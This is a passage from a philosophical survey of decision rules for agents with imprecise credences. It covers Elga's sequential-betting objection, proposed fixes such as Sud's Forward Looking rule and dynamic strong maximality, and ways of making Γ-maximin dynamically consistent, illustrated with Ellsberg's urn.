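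Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise credences as vague, so that, much as on Rinard's view, it can be indeterminate which option the agent should choose. The agent should accept only bet B on functions that give H a probability above 0.6, only bet A on those that give it less than 0.4, and both bets on those in between. On every function, then, at least one refusal is a mistake. An agent that refuses both bets has therefore determinately done something irrational, though it is indeterminate which refusal was irrational.

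Roberts can also satisfy Separability. After refusing bet A, the agent isn't determinately required to accept bet B. If the probability of H is below 0.4, refusing A was a mistake and accepting B would be another. What rationality requires for bet B is indeterminate in exactly the same way if the agent was never offered bet A. This answers Elga's objection about Sally, but it doesn't help her decide. She can still refuse bet A and then bet B, and so forgo a sure $5, without doing anything determinately wrong at the time.

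In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices once these assumptions are relaxed. One could also accept that no satisfactory choice rule exists and still deny that credences must be precise. Sud attributes a view of this kind to Jonathan Weisberg. Accepting a series of bets that is sure to lose reveals an inconsistency in what an agent with precise credences considers fair. An agent with imprecise credences may have no view about whether a bet is fair, so refusing both bets doesn't reveal the same inconsistency in its beliefs.

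### Predicting the second choice

Elga evaluates the bets one at a time, but an agent that knows bet B is coming should consider it when deciding on bet A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that this makes a difference under Γ-maximin. If the agent has accepted bet A, accepting bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it has a worst expected result of −$5, so the agent accepts bet B. If it has refused bet A, accepting bet B has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so it refuses bet B too. An agent that foresees this sees its first decision as a choice between $5 and nothing, and accepts both bets.

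Chandler proves that Γ-maximin leads the agent to accept at least one of the bets, whatever its range of credences in H. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credal set, is certain that it will choose rationally later and that its opinion of H won't change, and will remember its first choice. Since Elga hasn't argued against adding these assumptions, Chandler thinks Elga's argument doesn't rule out every imprecise view.

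But even if the agent looks ahead, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit it to refuse both bets. Suppose the agent expects to accept bet B with probability 1/2, whatever it does about bet A. On the function that gives H a probability of 0.8, bet B is worth $10, so the chance of accepting it later adds $5 to the value of either choice about A. Refusing bet A is then worth $5 and accepting it is worth nothing. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to refuse A, and later to refuse B. Maximality and interval dominance are more permissive, so they do too.

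The reply works only for rules that settle what the agent will do next, and Mahtani argues that imprecise credences don't normally settle this. Someone offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains at midday in London on a distant New Year's Day would readily pay 1 cent and refuse to pay 99, but at 45 cents they might waver and decide on a whim. With the same evidence and preferences, they could easily have made the opposite choice. Mahtani calls this unstable betting behaviour and considers it typical of people with imprecise credences. Such people can't predict whether they'll take bet B, so they can't begin the reasoning that led to accepting both bets.

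People's betting can also be unstable over time. Mahtani describes someone who accepts two such bets at ten o'clock, at 50 and 51 cents. Five minutes later, the bookmaker returns, says the slips have blown away, and offers the bets again, and this time the person refuses both. That seems normal, but the narrowing proposal would make it irrational. The planning and sequence proposals can allow it, provided they apply only to decisions that the agent has reason to treat as parts of a whole. On Mahtani's account, those two proposals therefore remain serious options, though they still face Elga's objection about Sally.

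Mahtani thinks Elga's view also faces a problem here. If precise credences don't guarantee stable betting, they don't explain why a rational person would accept one of the bets. If they do guarantee it, then nearly everyone lacks precise credences and is irrational on Elga's view, since nearly everyone wavers at some prices. Elga can reply that ideal rationality is a high standard, but refusing both bets seems foolish even by ordinary standards.

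Mahtani's argument is more convincing about people than about ideal agents. Someone who wavers at 45 cents isn't following Γ-maximin, but that doesn't show they shouldn't follow it. An agent that has adopted Γ-maximin after reflection could predict its choices quite well. It would still have to accept the rule's other consequences, including failing to carry out some of its own plans.

### Sud's forward-looking rule

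Sud tries to keep a permissive rule and meet all three of Elga's requirements. Separability prevents the agent's past choices from affecting how it evaluates bet B, but doesn't prevent it from considering bet B when it decides about bet A. Sud calls a sequence of choices admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the credal set. His rule, Forward Looking, then permits an action if:

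- the action begins at least one admissible sequence, counting only present and future choices
- it doesn't risk leading to an inadmissible sequence when some other action would avoid that risk.

In Elga's case, the agent knows that it may later accept or refuse bet B. If it refuses bet A, it may end up refusing both, which is inadmissible. If it accepts bet A, the sequence will be admissible whether it then accepts or refuses bet B. It must therefore accept bet A, and bet B remains optional.

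Sud proves that this works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same proposition, if the agent knows the series in advance. The proof uses each choice's break-even point, the credence at which the two bets are equally good. When a series includes choices whose break-even points lie within the agent's range of credences, the rule makes the agent choose throughout as if its credence were exactly the break-even point of the last such choice. If two bets tie at that credence, the agent may take either.

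As a result, the order of the bets oddly determines which one the agent has to accept. Bet B breaks even at 0.4, so when it comes last, the agent chooses as if its credence were 0.4 and has to accept bet A. If the bookmaker reverses the order, the agent chooses as if its credence were 0.6 and has to accept bet B. Sud accepts this consequence and doesn't find it objectionable. But it means that the bookmaker decides which credence in its range the agent acts on by choosing the order of the offers.

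The rule also depends on who will make the later choice. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same credences who will decide about bet B on its behalf and cares only about how much money the agent ends up with. The rule then lets the agent refuse bet A, even though the possible payoffs are the same. Sud replies that we don't feel the same need to avoid a double refusal when two people make the choices. That may be true, but Elga could equally take it as evidence that the agent's reasons have little to do with the money.

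The proof doesn't cover choices among three options, and Sud uses this to repair Elga's argument. A game show contestant whose credence in a proposition q ranges over [0, 1] picks one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. The table gives the total winnings in dollars, first if q is true and then if q is false.

| First choice | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
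| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

At the second choice, each door is best on some probability function: door 4 if q is certain to be true, door 5 if q is certain to be false, and door 6 if q has probability 0.5. But whether or not q is true, choosing door 5 after door 1 or door 3 is worse than choosing door 6 after door 2, and choosing door 4 after door 2 is worse than choosing door 6 after door 1. So even if the contestant looks ahead, every first choice leaves a permissible second choice that would make the whole sequence worse than another in every case.

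Bradley raises a different problem in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, which discusses rules from Moss, Rinard and Sud. These rules have trouble accounting for someone who avoids unknown odds over a series of choices, although such caution is part of the appeal of imprecise credences. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Someone who avoids unknown odds prefers a bet on red to a bet on yellow, but prefers a bet on yellow or black to a bet on red or black. The first preference fits only probability functions that give yellow less than 1/3, and the second fits only those that give it more than 1/3. A rule that judges a series of choices by one function at a time can therefore permit this pattern only as a tie, when yellow has a probability of exactly 1/3.

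It isn't obvious that a rule should do more for an agent that knows both choices are coming. If each bet has a prize of 100, betting on red and then on yellow or black wins exactly 100 in total, whatever the ball's colour. So does betting on yellow and then on red or black. An agent that paid extra for known odds in both choices would be paying to avoid a risk it didn't face.

### Applying maximality to plans

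The remaining option is to choose whole plans and give up Separability. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that an agent can have imprecise credences and still avoid sure losses if it follows a rule called dynamic strong maximality. Sami Petersen proposes this rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* for incomplete preferences, which don't rank every pair of options. Under maximality, an agent with a credal set can have incomplete preferences, because it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every credence function in the set.

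A plan is still open at some point if following it would have brought the agent there. Adapted to credal sets, the rule permits the agent to continue with an open plan if two conditions hold:

- Current condition: no other open plan has higher expected utility on every function in the agent's current credal set.
- Starting condition: no plan available at the start had higher expected utility on every function in the credal set the agent had then.

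Before the first of Elga's bets, the agent may plan to accept only bet A, only bet B, or both. It may not plan to refuse both, because accepting both is better by $5 on every credence function. If it refuses bet A, its current credences permit it either to accept or to refuse bet B. But refusing bet B would complete the plan of refusing both, which fails the starting condition, so the agent must accept bet B.

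The starting condition has to cover plans that the agent can no longer carry out. If it compared only the plans still open, it would exclude the plan of accepting both bets as soon as the agent refused bet A, and nothing would then count against refusing bet B.

Petersen aims to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can still be unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen gives conditions under which an agent that follows the rule has both properties. For credal sets, a completed plan is safe because if another plan had been better in every state, it would have had higher expected utility on every function, and the agent's plan would have failed the starting condition.

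The agent also never has reason to abandon such a plan, as long as it updates pointwise, every function gives positive probability to each point the agent might reach, and nobody predicts its choices. Suppose that at some later point another continuation were better on every function. Then changing the plan only from that point on would have made it better on every function at the start, so the original plan would have failed the starting condition. An agent that adopts a permitted plan is therefore dynamically consistent, even if its credences dilate.

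Applying maximality to whole plans also forbids paying to avoid free evidence. The version of maximality that Molinari considered allowed it. With the painted coin, paying any amount not to look is worse on every function than planning to look and then buy the ticket regardless of the result.

### How past choices come to matter

Under dynamic strong maximality, Sally must accept bet B if she has refused bet A, but may refuse bet B if nobody offered her bet A. Elga considers this result unacceptable, so the reply depends on rejecting Separability.

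This rejection is fairly modest. Resolute choice theorists hold that an agent should sometimes follow a plan even when another option would now serve its desires better, as someone who pays up in counterfactual mugging does. Dynamic strong maximality never requires this, because of the current condition. Sally's present credences leave open both taking and refusing bet B, and the rule uses her earlier situation only to choose between those options.

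Still, she can reasonably ask why her earlier situation should count. Her credences haven't changed, so her opinion about H was no better then. The starting condition adds only the option of accepting both bets, which she no longer has. It requires her to accept bet B because refusing it compares badly with that lost option. Elga would say that this gives her no reason to accept, and it is hard to name a reason that refers only to money.

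A defender could say that rationality applies to an agent over time, not just to its choices at each moment. That seems plausible for bets that come seconds apart as part of a single known arrangement. Brian Hedden and others who think rationality concerns only an agent's state at a given time would disagree, but they have less reason to worry about an agent refusing both bets. Elga has to judge the agent's choices together when he condemns the double refusal, and separately when he considers bet B. These two standards are consistent, since agents with precise credences meet both, but the reasons for accepting one weaken the case for the other.

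### Which moment the agent plans from

An agent that makes a new plan at every step by ordinary maximality can refuse bet A as part of a plan to take bet B, then forget that plan and refuse B too. In discussion with readers of *Winning isn't enough*, its defenders agreed that such an agent must also rule out plans that were worse from some fixed earlier perspective.

But checking each new plan against an earlier perspective isn't always enough. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die between the two bets, and the result is independent of H. Consider the plan of refusing bet A and then accepting bet B unless the die shows 7. If p is the probability of H, this plan is worth 0.9 × (25p − 10), which is $9 when p is 0.8. At that probability, every plan that includes bet A is worth at most $5. Among the plans that leave out bet A, taking bet B more often raises the plan's value if p is above 0.4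 and lowers it if p is below 0.4. So no single alternative is better on every function, and the plan passes the starting condition.

If the die shows 7, the agent may refuse bet B as part of this plan, and every other number has a matching plan that permits the same refusal. An agent that chooses a new plan after the roll can therefore refuse both bets whatever the die shows, even though each refusal belongs to a permitted plan. It can avoid this by keeping to the plan it chose at the start. Using E-admissibility instead of maximality also works here, because no function in the set favours a plan that refuses bet A and also refuses bet B after some roll. Allowing randomised plans works too, because accepting bet A with probability 0.1 and always accepting bet B is better than the plan for 7 on every function.

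Keeping to a plan is more demanding than avoiding options that were once inferior. The agent has to remember which of several permissible plans it picked and let that arbitrary pick determine what it does later. Elga's comparison with breaking mirrors is stronger here, because the agent may never have preferred the plan it picked to the other permissible plans.

The starting point also matters in other ways. If the agent hears about bet B only after refusing bet A, and starts planning then, it may refuse both. That seems right, and Sud agrees that such an agent has done nothing irrational. If the agent suspected all along that bet B might follow, and it can't randomise, maximality forbids planning to refuse both only if it was more than 50% confident that B would be offered. Otherwise, accepting every offer is no better than refusing every offer on the function that gives H a probability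 of 0.8.

An agent might also change its mind about H without new evidence. Suppose it refuses bet A, thinks again, and lowers its range from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.1, 0.3]. Bet B now has a negative expected gain on every function, so the current condition forbids accepting it. The starting condition still forbids refusing it, so the agent has no permissible option. Moss thinks refusing both bets can be reasonable in this kind of case. Dynamic strong maximality therefore offers stability only while the agent's opinions don't shift. A defender could restart the plan whenever the agent changes its mind, but would then have to explain why a whim at the second bet doesn't count as a change of mind.

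### Whether a coherent plan makes the agent precise

Some precise agent would choose each of the plans that the agent may adopt for Elga's bets. Accepting only bet A is best at a credence of 0.2, accepting both is best at 0.5, and accepting only bet B is best at 0.7. Once the agent has picked a plan, its behaviour fits a single probability function. Cian Dorr, whom Sud quotes, raises a worry about strict rules by asking what distinguishes an agent with a precise credence from one that has a set of credences and has picked a member as its guide.

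Part of the answer is that the rule can permit several plans, so two agents with the same credal set and the same utilities may choose differently without either making a mistake. Sud's Imprecision requirement concerns what a rule permits, so dynamic strong maximality satisfies it. Some permitted plans are also ones that no single function in the credal set ranks first, like the sure payment that maximality permitted in the earlier choice between a, b and a sure 0.45. But the agent has less of this freedom when planning for more decisions, as in the earlier choice of a picking strategy.

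A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar complaint about preferences. Decision theorists worry that an agent with incomplete preferences will gradually fill in the gaps as it makes choices, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The commenter says Petersen's rule just moves this to the beginning, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen replies that there will always be options between which the agent has no preference and the rule doesn't require a choice. Both seem right, because the agent's preferences can stay incomplete while its plan settles what it will do. This is more of a worry for someone who wants incomplete preferences for their effect on behaviour than for someone who wants them because they fit the evidence.

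A further argument tries to infer precise belief, or something close to it, from precise behaviour. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* pointed out that the agent should give some probability to facing bets on almost any question. To avoid an inferior plan, it must settle its betting odds in advance, and these odds will match some probability function P. The agent may bet only at odds that its credal set allows. The commenter concluded that P must be in the set, so P is reasonable to believe by the agent's own standards.

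DiGiovanni answered that this follows only if the credal set is convex. An agent whose set contains just 0.3 and 0.7 may plan to bet on H as someone with a credence of 0.5 would, because maximality permits the same plans whether or not the set includes the values in between. The commenter's argument shows at most that P is in the convex hull of the set. On DiGiovanni's view, P is only a mathematical device for describing the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not regard it as a reasonable set of beliefs.

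The commenter is right under E-admissibility, which allows the agent to adopt a plan only if it is best according to some function in the set. So whenever the possible bets are varied enough to reveal the agent's exact odds, P has to be one of the functions the agent considers reasonable. Someone who wants to keep P out of the set therefore needs maximality and has to accept the choices it allows. In the example of the two medical experts, these included paying a fee to make the treatment depend on the weather.

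## Worst-case choice over time

An agent that applies maximality to whole plans never has reason to abandon the plan it adopted. An agent that uses Γ-maximin can have such a reason, as the ticket on the painted coin showed. Economists have studied this problem closely because they often use Γ-maximin to model people who avoid unknown odds. AI researchers have also encountered it while working on agents that plan for the worst case.

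### A plan the agent drops

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and tells the agent whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins the same prize if the bet is correct.

The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. If x is the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the plan to bet on red wins with probability 1 − x. That probability could be as low as 1/3, so Γ-maximin requires choosing the plan to bet on black.

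Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates pointwise. Each function in its credal set gives red a new probability of:

(1/3) / (1/3 + x) = 1 / (1 + 3x)

This ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility at the start | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest expected utility after "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 |

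Γ-maximin now requires the bet on red. An agent that can randomise would toss a fair coin instead, which is worth 1/2 on every function, but that wasn't its plan either. The agent can foresee this, so if it can't randomise, it would pay up to 1/3 at the start to commit itself to black or, as with the painted coin, to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

The plan to bet on black looked safe because the agent would also win on yellow, and the fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the chance of yellow no longer makes up for a lack of black balls. The bet on black is now worthless according to the function on which there are no black balls, although that function initially gave the same plan a 2/3 chance of winning.

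There is no conflict if yellow pays nothing. The plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while the plan to bet on black might have no chance of winning, so the agent plans to bet on red and later does so.

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use a similar pair of problems to show what any solution must give up. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the two problems have the same possible colours, bets and payoffs, so a rule that depends only on what can still happen must treat them alike. But the best plan at the start was to bet on black in one problem and red in the other. The agent must therefore either give up one of those initial preferences or let its choice depend on what the bets would have paid if the ball had been yellow.

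### Two games against a bookie

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) treat Γ-maximin as a game against a bookie and ask when the bookie picks the worst probability function.

In their first game, the bookie picks before anyone learns anything. For the urn, this means deciding how many of the 60 balls are black. An agent that plans to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the bookie does. If the bookie leaves out the black balls, the ball drawn will probably be yellow, in which case the agent still wins.

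In the second game, the bookie picks a probability function only after both players know that the ball isn't yellow. The bookie can then leave out the black balls without losing anything, so betting on black is a bad idea.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The agent's equilibrium strategy is the plan with the best worst case at the start in the first game, and the choice with the best worst case after conditionalising in the second. They conclude that "there is no real inconsistency here", as long as the agent works out which game it is playing and uses the right strategy throughout. The agent with the urn goes wrong by planning for the first game and then choosing as if it were in the second.

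The games also explain how free evidence can seem harmful. In the second game the bookie sees the evidence too, and may make better use of it than the agent. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, the agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and knows that it is 1 with probability 2/3. It first sees the value of X, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. The best plan in the first game is to ignore X and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. But if the agent conditionalises on X, the probability that Y is 1 dilates to [0, 1], whichever value it sees. It then tosses a coin and expects to be wrong half the time.

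The best initial plan doesn't always ignore the evidence, however. Grünwald and Halpern give a variation on the Monty Hall problem in which the best plan depends on the evidence but doesn't follow from conditionalising on it.

The first game seems to describe the urn better, since nobody changes the balls after announcing that the one drawn isn't yellow. But Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents don't face a bookie. These agents prepare for the worst because they know only that the true probabilities are somewhere in the set. On this diagnosis, such an agent should keep guarding against the same worst case, but the diagnosis doesn't provide an updated credal set from which Γ-maximin would recommend the original plan.

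### Adding functions to the credal set

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, make the agent consistent by requiring its credal set to be rectangular. In a case with one piece of evidence, this means that if the probabilities of the possible results come from one function in the set, and the conditional probabilities given each result come from any other functions in the set, the combined function is also in the set.

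Suppose every function gives a positive probability to everything the agent might learn. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who uses Γ-maximin at every stage is then dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates pointwise. In the two games, the bookie gains nothing by waiting if the set is rectangular, because the set already contains every combination the bookie could produce by picking a new function after the evidence.

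The original set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. To make it so, the agent has to combine the probability of "not yellow" on one function, which is 1/3 + x, with the conditional probability of red on another, which is 1/(1 + 3x′). The probability of red on the combined function is:

(1/3 + x) / (1 + 3x′)

The probability of red is 1/3 if x and x′ are equal, but not otherwise. If x is 0 and x′ is 2/3, red has probability 1/9, as if the urn contained 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow. If x is 2/3 and x′ is 0, red has probability 1. So the agent's credence in red ranges over [1/9, 1], even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

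With this larger set, the plan to bet on black has a worst case of 0, because one function makes red certain. The plan to bet on red still has a worst case of 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and later does so. Its plan and later choice are consistent, but only because it no longer prefers the plan it knows will win with probability 2/3.

Epstein and Schneider point out this problem themselves, using a narrower range for the unknown colour, from 1/6 to 1/2. Even then, making the set rectangular lowers the worst case for betting on black from 2/3 to 4/9, which is below the worst case of 1/2 for betting on red. They conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in some settings where the odds are unknown.

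The new set also depends on what the agent expects to hear. If the agent expected to learn whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is yellow, the original set would already be rectangular, and the agent's credence in red would stay at 1/3. Two agents with the same information about the urn could therefore have very different credences in red just because they expect different announcements, which is hard to accept if credences are supposed to reflect evidence. The new set violates the Principal Principle too, since the agent knows that the chance of red is 1/3.

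Epstein and Schneider reply to this kind of worry by distinguishing the probabilities that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences. Only the second set has to be rectangular, because it also reflects the agent's reasoning about later choices. That makes the extra functions less absurd, but the set is then no longer a credal set in philosophers' usual sense. The agent would also still refuse to pay more than 1/9 for a bet on red that wins 1.

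Rectangular sets are more natural when the agent's information comes one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that rises or falls by 1 in each period. The agent thinks the probability of a rise is between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, whatever has happened so far. If it allows every combination of values in that range, its set is rectangular from the start. The fixed number of red balls links the two stages of the urn, but here the agent knows no probability that links different periods, so it doesn't have to give up any known probability.

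*Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos 2017) shows that making the urn's set rectangular by removing functions, instead of adding them, would remove all the imprecision. If a rectangular set contains two functions with different probabilities for black, it also contains their combination, on which red doesn't have a probability of 1/3. A rectangular set that respects the known number of red balls can therefore contain only one function. Riedel and colleagues prefer to let the agent add functions that its information rules out, which they call "overselection", because the alternative is to maximise expected utility with a precise credence. They also give conditions that keep the additions within the smallest rectangular set containing the original one.

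In a related proposal by Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), the agent also works backwards from the last stage and ignores payoffs that are no longer possible. They accept that such an agent may care when it gets its information, even if nothing else changes.

### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the initial set of probability functions but change how the agent updates it. The agent conditionalises only some of the functions, selected so that the plan it chose at the start is still best.

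In the version where yellow pays 1, for example, the agent can conditionalise only the functions on which the probability of black was at least 1/3. Its new range is [1/2, 2/3] for black and [1/3, 1/2] for red. Betting on black now has a worst case of 1/2, which is better than the worst case of betting on red and no worse than that of tossing a coin. If yellow pays nothing, the agent instead conditionalises the functions on which the probability of black was at most 1/3. Its range for red is then [1/2, 1], so it can carry out its plan to bet on red.

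The function on which black has a probability of exactly 1/3 belongs to both selections, so it might seem that the agent could keep only this function and forget about the original problem. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option. On this urn, it could be a sure payment of 0.55 if the ball isn't yellow. The best plans at the start are the same as before:

| | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Plan to take the payment |
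|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case if yellow pays 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Worst case if yellow pays 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.18 |

To prefer black to the sure payment after learning "not yellow", the agent must keep only functions that now give black at least 0.55. To prefer red, it must keep only functions that now give red at least 0.55. No function does both, so the sets the agent needs in the two problems have no function in common.

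This method preserves both of the original preferences. It works for any initial set of the kind Γ-maximin uses and any evidence that is possible according to all the functions, whereas a rectangular set works only for the sequence of evidence the agent prepared it for.

But if the updated sets represent beliefs, those beliefs are very odd. Suppose two agents know the same things about the urn and both learn that the ball isn't yellow. The one who would have won on yellow now considers black at least as likely as red, and the one who wouldn't have won considers red more likely than black, or at least as likely. Yet a prize for yellow is no evidence about the number of black balls. Elga objects to narrowing one's credences to fit past choices because putting on a poncho is no evidence of rain, and the same objection applies here.

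Hanany and Klibanoff can avoid this objection by treating the updated set only as a description of the agent's preferences. They follow Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who think that a consistent agent may let earlier choices influence later ones. But the updated set still depends on the original problem. An agent that remembers everything it has learnt about the urn but has forgotten what yellow would have paid can't work out how to bet.

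### Carrying forward lost payoffs

Infra-Bayesianism handles the urn without discarding any functions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as part of AI alignment theory, for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis can specify some features of the environment exactly and leave others open, and the agent assumes the worst about the open ones. Kosoy traces the update rule to *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, and considers the main novelty to be combining it with the theory of agents that learn from rewards.

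When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something, it keeps two pieces of information for each function:

- the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them up to add to 1
- the expected payoff from the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

To evaluate an option, the agent adds the expected payoff from the remaining outcomes to the payoff it has carried forward. In the urn example, a function that gives black a probability of x keeps 1/3 for red and x for black. If yellow pays 1, it also carries forward 2/3 − x. The agent then compares its bets as follows:

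| Black balls in the urn | Carried forward from yellow | Total for betting on red | Total for betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst total is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, there is nothing to carry forward. The worst total is then 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. (The full rule also subtracts a constant from all the totals and rescales them, but this doesn't change their order.)

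The totals are the expected utilities that the corresponding plans had at the start, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it did then. In Grünwald and Halpern's terms, it keeps playing the first game. The same method would make the agent ignore X when predicting Y, because predicting 1 regardless of X is still the best plan.

An agent with one probability function can normally ignore lost payoffs, because they add the same amount to every option. In a credal set, that amount differs between functions, so it affects which function is worst for each option. Lost payoffs can matter even with a single function if someone predicts the agent's choices. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent would have received on tails depends on whether it pays on heads, so an agent that keeps counting that payoff pays the $10. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an advantage.

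Others may find it a serious drawback. The agent is certain that the ball isn't yellow, but what it would have won on yellow still determines its bet. When an agent applies maximality to whole plans, the past never overrides its current credences, but here it overrides a choice that Γ-maximin would otherwise require. Someone who thinks only red and black should matter to the agent now will say that it is protecting itself against a risk that has already passed.

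Defenders can reply that the agent adopted worst-case reasoning to guarantee a good result from the start, and that it keeps this guarantee only by sticking to the plan. Over many draws, the agent would win at least two thirds of the time by betting on black, but might win only a third of the time by betting on red. Before the draw, this is a good reason to want to be an agent that bets on black. Whether it is also a reason to bet on black after learning "not yellow" is the same question that was disputed about the plans in Elga's bets.

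The agent's beliefs and values also become harder to separate. An agent that updates pointwise needs to know only what it has learnt, but an infra-Bayesian agent also needs to know how much it values the outcomes it has ruled out and what it would have done if they had occurred. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, it doesn't have to update as if the evidence favoured black in one problem and red in the other.

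### Updating by likelihood

In the urn example, yellow pays the highest possible amount, so replacing black balls with yellow ones can never lower the infra-Bayesian agent's total. Its worst case is therefore always the function on which the urn contains no yellow balls, which is also the function that made "not yellow" most probable. So the agent bets as it would under maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the functions that gave the evidence its highest probability and conditionalises those.

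Maximum-likelihood updating generally doesn't make the agent consistent. It gives red a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red but then bets on black.

The rule can disrupt plans even if the agent doesn't reason about worst cases. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov 2025) describes an agent that chooses using a single best guess but also keeps a set of other plausible probability functions. When it learns something, it replaces its best guess with the plausible function that made the evidence most likely, or the one closest to its old guess if there are several, and then conditionalises. If its initial guess gives each colour a probability of 1/3, it is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but after learning that the ball isn't yellow, it prefers black.

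Suleymanov motivates this by suggesting that the news may be evidence that the urn contains more black balls than yellow ones. It is, but that isn't enough reason to favour black. Someone who started out considering every mixture of black and yellow equally likely would now expect about 35 black balls instead of 30. But their credence that the drawn ball is black, which already takes this shift into account, would be exactly 1/2, the same as for red. The model may still describe real people well. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which about one in five of the participants who were neutral towards unknown odds violated dynamic consistency.

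Hill's *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022) develops a more gradual version. The agent has several nested credal sets, and the smaller sets represent more definite beliefs, held with less confidence. When the agent learns something, it removes the functions in each set that gave the evidence less than that set's threshold probability, and conditionalises the rest. The thresholds are lower for the larger sets. If no function in a set reaches the threshold, the agent gives up that set and relies on the larger ones. Pointwise updating and maximum-likelihood updating are both special cases.

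Unlike the other methods, Hill's rule lets a surprise make precise beliefs imprecise. An investor might rely on one precise model of the market until prices move in a way to which the model gave almost no probability. The investor would then abandon the model for a wider set of alternatives in which they had more confidence.

In the urn example, a threshold of 2/3 for "not yellow" keeps exactly the functions on which black had a probability of at least 1/3. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent could keep these same functions when yellow pays 1, so Hill's agent carries out its plan to bet on black. But Hill's agent selects functions by the evidence rather than the plan, so it also keeps them when yellow pays nothing, and in that case it abandons its plan to bet on red.

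## The difficulty of choosing among the rules

Every way of making Γ-maximin consistent over time has some drawback for the agent. A natural alternative is a rule that is already consistent, but nobody has found one without drawbacks of its own. Bradley compares the main candidates property by property and finds none entirely satisfactory. Troffaes makes a similar comparison and concludes that the choice depends on the decision maker's goals and the size of the problem.

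### What each rule gives up

Four questions separate the main rules:

| | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can narrowing the credal set make a rejected option permissible? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can the rule reject an option that it permits against each rival alone? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can it permit an option that is worse than some mixture of the others on every function? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
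| Can the agent discard rejected continuations early without affecting the result? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Troffaes counts the first property in favour of the three permissive rules, because they permit fewer options as beliefs become more definite. Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, and may select a different one when the agent knows more. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure 0.45 and the bet *a*, which pays 1 if H is true. Γ-maximin requires the sure 0.45 when the range for H is [0.3, 0.7], but requires the bet when the range is [0.6, 0.7]. A defender of Γ-maximin can reasonably answer that better evidence makes caution unnecessary.

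Bradley thinks the second property counts against E-admissibility. A diner who would accept steak when the alternative is fish, and also when it is chicken, should still accept it when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this property by ruling out the sure 0.45 only when both a and b (the bet against H) are available.

Attempts to improve on E-admissibility can make this kind of problem worse. Levi used Γ-maximin to break ties among E-admissible options. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin, and can either bet on heads, for £10 or nothing, or take a sure £3. Both options are E-admissible, so the agent takes the £3, which has the better worst case. Now suppose the agent is also offered a bet that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. Whatever the probability of heads, one of the two bets has an expected value above £4, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible. Of the two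 bets, the one on heads has the better worst case, so the agent chooses it. Adding an option that the agent doesn't take has changed its choice from the £3 to the bet on heads.

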